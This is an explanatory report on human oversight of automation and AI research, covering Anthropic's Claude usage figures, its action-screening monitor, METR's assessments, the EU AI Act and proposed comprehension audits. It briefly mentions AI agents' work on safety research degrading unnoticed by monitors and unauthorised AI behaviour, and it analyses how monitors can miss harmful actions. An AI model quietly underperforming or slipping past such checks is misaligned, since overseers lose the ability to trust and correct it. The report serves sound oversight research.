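The reports contain some evidence of failures that people caught. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen the GPS become unreliable for a few minutes, usually with a loud alarm, and had worked out how to deal with it. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without causing a disaster on this scale. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also briefly explains why large blackouts are rare, crediting planning for the worst single loss, spare capacity, backups and operators who deal with small problems quickly. But none of these passages gives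 the number of failures people caught, so they cannot provide a success rate.

Investigators' explanations also depend more on the laboratory evidence than they seem to. The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues to explain why the ship's officers had monitored the GPS poorly. The explanation is plausible, but an accident explained this way illustrates the theory without separately testing it. Nobody could observe how the same officers would have behaved on that voyage with a less reliable receiver.

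Claims about what would have prevented an accident vary in strength. The Task Force used a model of the grid to test its claim about cutting off customers. The SEC's claim that a second technician could have spotted the missed server is a judgement, though a plausible one. Judgements about cause can include judgements about duty. The Task Force acknowledges that it linked causes to the organisations responsible for anticipating what could go wrong. Linking them helps keep the blame from falling only on the nearest operator.

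The PocketOS evidence is the least settled. Crane wrote during the crisis, after contacting lawyers, and Railway was defending a product it sells. No independent investigator has reconciled their accounts the way the NTSB reconciled those of the ship's officers and equipment makers.

Railway's new delay could help show roughly how often people notice mistakes in time, which none of the accident reports can do. A user who reverses a deletion within 48 hours may have caught a mistake, although some will just have changed their minds. Railway could compare these reversals with the requests it gets to recover data after the 48 hours.

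## What AI companies disclose about AI that does their research

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether people still guide that work, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, and in 2026 it let an outside evaluator examine unpublished data.

### More code than people can read

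Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main programs in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes some that no person wrote by hand. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

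The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures only quantity.

Such growth would increase the time engineers spend on review. In an invented example, each engineer in 2024 produced 100 lines a day and reviewed one colleague's output at 300 lines an hour, which took 20 minutes. At eight times the output, reviewing would take 2 hours 40 minutes, a third of an eight-hour day. If output then tripled, it would take the whole day.

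Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and says elsewhere in the same report that this has already begun. The greater danger is that a company removes the bottleneck by reviewing less, since a bottleneck at least means that code is still waiting for someone to read it. Open-source AI projects already accept most changes from their busiest accounts without review by a second person.

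### Falling corrections

Anthropic's staff also corrected, redirected and took over from Claude steadily less often over a year, even on problems where the engineer was not sure what the answer would look like. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two or three days.

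The success rate is weaker evidence than that story. A Claude model judged each session from its record, counting it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 30 sessions out of 100, the user catches 24 of them, and the judge notices only what the user noticed. Then 76 sessions will look successful, but six of those will contain a mistake. If Claude instead makes a serious mistake in 60 sessions and the user still catches 24, the success rate is again 76%, but 36 of the apparent successes contain a mistake. The judge may spot some mistakes that the user missed, which would make the success rate more accurate, but Anthropic does not report how many.

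Claude improved greatly over those months. Anthropic tests every new model by having it rewrite a small training program to run faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. The program must pass fixed correctness checks, so the score doesn't depend on how willing people are to correct Claude. Better work therefore probably explains a good part of the fall in corrections, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

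### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that any AI company could publish: how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. The figure that drew the most attention was the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share was 1% in March, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

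The word comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. A Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the levels. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, which leaves more than 64% for level 3.

| Level | Claude's part in the work | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully autonomous | 0% |
| 4 | Leads | 26% |
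| 3 | Collaborates | More than 64% |
| Below 3 | Smaller | Less than 10% |

On this scale, Claude leads a project when it does more than collaborate but people still supervise. The scale describes how the work is divided, so a Claude-led project counts towards the 26% whether the scientist supervising it could defend every step or has read only the summary.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. This is a practical way to classify a huge amount of work, but a Claude model might overstate or understate Claude's contribution. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, though switching to a newer rating model could change the bias. Park notes that outside verification would need a common method and a third party or another company's model to check the rating model.

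### Thirty thousand agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. KSL reports that the monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. According to Park, people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

A billion decisions in August is about 370 a second. Spending ten seconds on each would require about 3,700 people on duty at all times. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 actions in the month, or 4,800 a week. Even if all 50 human reviews in a week concerned blocked actions, people looked at only about 1% of the blocks. They reviewed one case for every 4.5 million decisions.

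For nearly all of these actions, the gate that Baum and Laux describe is a program, and the people responsible for it are out of the loop. That can be a sound design if people set good limits in advance, as engineers do for fuel injection. But an agent can surprise its designers in far more ways than an engine can, so much more depends on how well the monitor recognises actions that nobody anticipated.

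The share of all actions that were blocked does not measure how many of the harmful ones the monitor catches. If every block was justified, the monitor stopped 95% of harmful actions if the agents attempted 22,000 in August, but only 10% if they attempted 210,000. Anthropic would have reported the same figure, one blocked action in 47,000, in both cases. Park says that to judge the monitor, outsiders would need its detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past it.

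A monitor can also miss work that is merely bad. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its monitors had mostly missed a drop in the quality of its model's work on safety research. An agent that abandons a promising solution may do nothing that a monitor would have reason to block.

OpenAI also promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it began with six, according to KSL. Like accident reports, these cannot show how often people catch such behaviour in time.

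Anthropic's third measure was the share of its computing power for AI research that went to safety work. In one week of July, that share was about 6%. For research that AI itself carried out, it was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

### METR's assessment

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has had the closest outside look at this process. Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on the dangers of automating its own research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge AI's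 effect on their own work poorly.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements in its models. In the private version, Anthropic was even less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup and that Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

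METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who goes further and says the company seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A warning threshold is useful only if people can tell when they have reached it, and the company and its reviewers disagreed about that several months later.

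METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Between 12 August and 29 October, its team studied test scores for unreleased models, training data and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not get to. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give the estimates behind this conclusion:

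| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

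Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose which of them depended on redacted material. But its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration is especially hard to assess because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

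The assessment measured speed, which affects guidance because people need time to notice a problem and respond. Suppose a safety study takes three months. At the old rate of improvement, Anthropic's models would have made three months' progress by the time it ended. At twice that rate, they make what used to be six months' progress, and the study may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Outsiders have even less time, since the company can use a new model internally well before the public hears of it.

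But people may still be guiding a process that has become faster. METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR's evidence suggests that in October 2026 people were still doing or directing the most important work.

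### What the staff say

*When AI builds itself* includes remarks that Anthropic employees made in internal discussions and allowed the company to publish. One employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter. On other days everything breaks, they cannot understand why, and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

That is one person's account of some bad days, and Anthropic chose which remarks to print. It still deserves to be taken seriously because it describes firsthand what Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The employee notices the loss of understanding only when something breaks, which is when they need that understanding most. Another employee had not written any code for about five months. By itself, that shows a change in the job rather than a loss of skill, since a good engineering manager might not write code either.

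A third employee missed asking colleagues for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but each favour used to create "a little mutual awareness". Losing that contact may affect the work as well as morale. Naur held that programmers keep a program's theory alive partly by working alongside people who already have it. A team that takes every question to Claude may solve each problem sooner but learn less about what colleagues are doing.

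Other testimony is more positive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, the average estimate in informal polls on the company's chat system was about 12 times. Anthropic thought the March estimate was somewhat high, and METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. Respondents were judging their own output, which can grow much faster than the models improve if most of the extra experiments lead nowhere.

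### The case that people still guide the work

Anthropic believes that people still choose the goals. In one of its studies, for example, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and a group of Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem was an open one in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the result was no better than the weak supervisor could achieve alone, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power.

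People delegated the work by setting a goal, and the agents found a way to reach it, with a near-perfect score on the smaller problem. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Setting the goal did not settle whether the result was useful, because someone still had to know that the larger problem existed and try the method there.

Researchers' judgement during the work also still seems to be useful. Anthropic searched real research sessions for moments when a researcher had gone off course, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated the suggestion of the best model in April 2026 above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because people had chosen badly in all of these cases, Anthropic repeated the test on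 127 moments when they had chosen well. There the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that a researcher who let Claude decide every time would lose many good decisions as well as bad ones. The samples don't show how often researchers choose well in ordinary work.

People can set the direction of research without giving it much attention. Anthropic expects that if people mostly set direction while Claude does the rest, each person will steer far more work than before. A researcher who used to spend a week on one project and now directs ten has, on average, half a day a week for each. That may be enough to choose sensible goals, but it leaves less time to check whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault in the data. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at knowing which results to trust.

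Anthropic has partly replaced human reading of its code with a Claude reviewer, which now examines every proposed change before it goes in. When the company tested such reviews on old code, it found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. This is a good result, because its engineers had missed all of those bugs.

In the same test, the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds of the bugs. The test also used bugs from code that Anthropic attributes to its engineers, and Claude might be worse at finding mistakes in code written by another copy of Claude. In Anthropic's earlier experiment with planted commands, the human testers and the automated checker tended to miss the same ones, so two reviewers can add less protection than their separate scores suggest. Anthropic also did not report how many false alarms the reviewer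 raises, and engineers who see too many may stop reading its comments.

Judging by the published evidence, people at Anthropic could still intervene and still chose most of the goals. They clearly no longer watched most of what the agents did, and could not have. How well they understood the results is least certain, because the figures that best support a loss of understanding, such as the growth in code and the fall in corrections, could be explained almost as well by Claude having improved.

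### Counting the errors that people miss

The best way to distinguish between these explanations would be to track the share of known errors in Claude's work that the responsible people catch over time. Anthropic could plant errors of a fixed difficulty in copies of real projects, including both bugs and research errors, such as a misleading comparison or a conclusion that the data do not support. It would then record how many the supervising researcher found and how many the automated reviewer found without help.

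Suppose the company planted 100 errors in the spring and 100 in the autumn, while corrections of Claude's ordinary work fell by half. If researchers caught 80 of the planted errors in the spring and 79 in the autumn, they were checking as well as before, and Claude was probably making fewer mistakes. A drop from 80 to 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance with 100 errors each time, so weaker checking would explain some of the fall in corrections.

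The automated reviewer's score would show how much such a drop mattered. If the reviewer caught nearly all the errors that people had started to miss, the company might have lost little by letting people read less. If it missed them too, nobody would catch them. Anthropic's planned embedded evaluators could run the test and publish two or three percentages, which would hardly help other developers build a faster model.

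## Laws and rules that require human oversight

Most laws on human oversight require an organisation to appoint an overseer and give that person certain tools and training. They seldom require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. The best-known oversight requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives benefits.

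### What Article 14 requires

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Some measures can be part of the system itself. The provider can leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Together they must enable overseers to do five things:

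| What overseers must be able to do | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Attention and understanding |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Attention to contrary evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Power to intervene |
| Stop the system in a safe state, with a button or similar procedure | Power to intervene |

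The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The AI Act's clause on automation bias names a psychological tendency, which is unusual for a law, but requires only awareness of it. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about the bias solved only part of the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a benefits official who is given 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even if the software company has warned them about the bias.

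Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a list. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9%, but the figure could be close to 30% if the same lookalikes fool them both. Lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and in those settings a false match can lead to an arrest.

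### A requirement that does not yet apply

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it in July. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

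Older systems get more time. If a company launches a recruitment program in November 2027, private employers can keep using it without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. If the program is intended for public employment offices, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

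### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with a real case. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and machines work together, and three are about the overseers.

One assumption behind human oversight is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. A program may flag a case as uncertain but have no way to refer it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that a benefits program alert an official when, for example, someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. This would direct the official's attention to the cases most likely to need it, but only if the program can recognise them as unusual.

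Another requirement is that overseers have the power to overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In England in 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to alter the algorithm.

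Overseers may also have the power to correct a system but not want to use it. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

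The EDPS proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. A manager who accepts every recommendation would therefore not count as a safeguard. Like accident reports, the twelve cases are not evidence of how common such failures are.

### Green's review of 41 policies

The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a poor system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, had already made this the centre of a broader argument. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world and found three approaches:

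| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machines | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | An agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve everything |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm |
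| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual components rarely improve decisions |

Green first concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overruled a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

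The evidence is mixed. Green notes that staff in Allegheny County, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. A judge who departs from a score may also have relevant information that the program lacks, so a high rate of overruling does not by itself show bad judgement. The racial difference is harder to defend this way.

His second conclusion is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems by making them seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to consult the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this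 is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it never does.

In this case, the court relied on human discretion to justify a tool it did not fully trust. It is harder to show that the court would otherwise have banned the tool, since it might have found another reason to allow it. Green's claim about legitimacy is therefore a plausible interpretation, but it has less direct evidence than his claim about human performance.

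He recommends moving the main check earlier. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Such a review would have suited Robodebt, because the fault was in the rule itself. It lets people outside the agency intervene before anyone depends on the system. But it examines the system only as it is on the day of approval, and programs in use keep changing.

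### Moral crumple zones

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

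Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but the department's leaders chose to use the system.

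The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin presents the driver as a crumple zone because prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Laboratory research suggests that almost anyone's mind would wander in that job, but this driver chose to watch a show and had a brake. According to the EDPS, federal investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Blaming the driver was therefore reasonable, provided that it did not excuse the company.

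Htin would change what courts require of organisations. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The same comparison can be used to decide whether a check is worth making. Suppose a hospital could spend €20,000 a year on a better warning display and cut the annual chance of a €1 million injury from 6% to 1%. The display would prevent an expected €50,000 of harm a year, so a hospital that refused to buy it would be negligent. Htin would also require organisations to train overseers on how their system fails, as well as on how it normally works. The doctor using the system doesn't control what the hospital buys or what training it provides.

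### Reasons to keep human review

Human review of decisions can still be useful. Green rejects letting governments rely on algorithms alone, and some kinds of review avoid the problems of watching a reliable machine.

Appeals are one example, because the person affected often knows that a decision is wrong and has a strong reason to say so. Suppose a benefits program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If 40 of the people it wronged appeal, along with 2% of everyone else, an official receives 238 appeals, and about one in six concerns a real error. An official who reviewed every decision would find an error in only one case in a hundred. At half an hour per case, the appeals would take 119 hours, compared with 5,000 for all the decisions. Reviewing only the appeals therefore makes it much easier for officials to stay attentive and keep up with the work.

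But the other 60 people get no help. Green argues that a right to human review puts the burden on people the system has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise that right. Appeals therefore work best alongside random checks of decisions that nobody has challenged.

Another reason for human oversight is that the people who write a rule cannot anticipate every family's circumstances. Someone reviewing an unusual case can notice that applying the rule would defeat its purpose. Reviewing many decisions together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, can also reveal problems that no single case does. For example, a review of a thousand rejected loans may show that the program treats one group worse than another, even if each rejection looks reasonable on its own.

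The last reason is responsibility. Someone who loses a benefit can reasonably expect a person to explain the decision and answer for it. This gives the agency a reason to have an official who understands the decision and can reverse it, not just one who can be blamed for it.

### Testing people and slowing machines

Some industries go further than requiring an overseer. They test the person's competence or give people more time.

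The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate reactor controls. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they must requalify through regular written examinations and a yearly operating test, and must work a minimum number of shifts to stay on active duty. These rules address Bainbridge's concern about lost practice. The number of accidents they prevent is hard to measure because US power reactors do not run with unlicensed operators for comparison. The main support for licensing is general evidence that unused knowledge fades.

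Airline pilots also have to return to the simulator regularly for training and checks. In tests by Casner and colleagues, however, refresher practice with puzzling instrument readings made no visible difference. Recurrent training may therefore leave people unprepared for failures it does not cover.

Trading halts require no special competence, and they give people time to intervene even if nobody yet understands what is happening. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% before the last part of the day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day.

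The best-known evidence comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. US regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause, and that prices stabilised and then began to recover. One episode cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the pause. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, but regulators suspended the halt after it stopped trading twice in four days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in.

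A market-wide halt also would not have stopped Knight Capital, whose faulty program disrupted individual shares without bringing down the whole index. Halts suit activities that can safely stop, and licences suit work with a fairly settled body of knowledge. The lack of settled knowledge has also limited banking supervision. Supervisors have for years expected banks to document their models and to record and correct problems. The revised US guidance of 2026, as Bodkin and colleagues quote it, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers an ordinary credit-scoring model but not an AI agent, though a bank may still have to control the excluded systems under other rules.

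### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of competence for the companies that develop AI. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors. The audit has six stages:

1. The auditors, who need expert technical knowledge, spend time learning the company's systems and methods.
2. They follow the company's work and watch for warning signs, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers write fewer comments.
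3. They choose a "contribution" to examine, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They pick some at random and others because of the risk.
4. They study the work, give the team short notice and question it for up to about ninety minutes. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. The auditors then award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
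5. The team can appeal to a review board. After a failure, development of the contribution stops, as does any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release anything.
6. The auditors report on trends and revise their standards.

At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the system. The team needs to understand deeply the design, the code and its own decisions. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

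An invented case in the paper shows what the questioning could reveal. A team has built a program that runs experiments and passes the best version of a model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see this in the code. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could rank first on scores it never produced. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit even though colleagues had reviewed every change it made to the code.

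In a second hypothetical case, an engineer repeats a test that gave a strange result and reports only the new figure. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first result but can explain exactly what they did and what remains unknown. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more careful, because the audit assesses understanding rather than research quality.

### Why seventeen audits

Auditors could examine only a sample of the work. Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability *P*, the auditors need

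*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, this gives

*n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.008.

Sixteen audits fall just short of 99%, so the auditors need 17. Bodkin and colleagues suggest this as a modest quarterly number.

Seventeen audits are much less likely to catch a failure when failures are rarer. If 5% of contributions would fail, all 17 would pass 42% of the time, and auditors would need 90 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A quarter with no failed audits therefore suggests that a company's problem is not very widespread, but it is weak evidence that nearly everyone understands their work. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognised only 80% of failures when the true rate was 25%, they would need 21 audits instead of 17.

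### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used comprehension audits in practice. They propose a trial of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setup. They note that if no team failed, either staff understand their work or the audit is poor at detecting when they don't. To help find out which, a company could include a few teams that had only just read about the work they were explaining, without telling the auditors which teams these were. If those teams passed, it would show that the audit was too easy.

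Staff might cram before the meeting, though short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder. Anyone who learns the code by cramming has fixed part of the problem, but the audit would then overestimate how well the company understands the work that nobody examined.

Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and companies racing their competitors may weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues respond that the law could make audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Engineers could also be blamed for a failed audit even if they had little control over the problems it found. To prevent this, the proposal makes the team collectively responsible and forbids managers from punishing individuals. It would still be difficult to stop managers from holding a delayed release against the engineers whose answers caused it.

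A more basic objection is that other AI systems could review the work instead of people. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such review to be adequate. A machine check was enough to establish the Riemann hypothesis, but AI research experiments rarely come with such a complete statement of what to check.

The audits are mainly meant to restore understanding. They may also make staff more attentive, because people who expect questions have a reason to read what they approve, and earlier experiments found that accountability can improve checking. The pause after a failure also gives people the power to intervene. But each audit covers a single contribution, so it could miss a fault that arises when two teams' work interacts.

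### Outside evaluators and a required wait

In 2026 AI companies accepted some outside scrutiny of how they develop their models. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

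These evaluators bring outside attention and understanding, and publication gives others a chance to act. METR's first assessment showed both the value of this access and how much redactions can limit what readers learn. The evaluators have no general power to stop the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's commitment includes testing whether its own staff understand what they are building.

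The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. Whether the audits restore any understanding will depend on whether those standards require auditors to question people as well as inspect documents.

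In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

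Like a trading halt, the wait would give people time to find a problem in a model and intervene before the next model depends on it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar study would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The time would help only if someone used it to examine the model and had the authority to act on the result. No one has tried such a wait, so the case for it is mostly the general argument that control fails when events move faster than people can respond.

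Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation for their own benefit. The concern is reasonable for compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, because a large company can pay for them more easily than a small competitor can. It applies less clearly to the wait, which would mainly slow the companies that already have the strongest models. Lawmakers could partly address the objection by applying the rules only above a high capability threshold, set by someone other than the leading companies.
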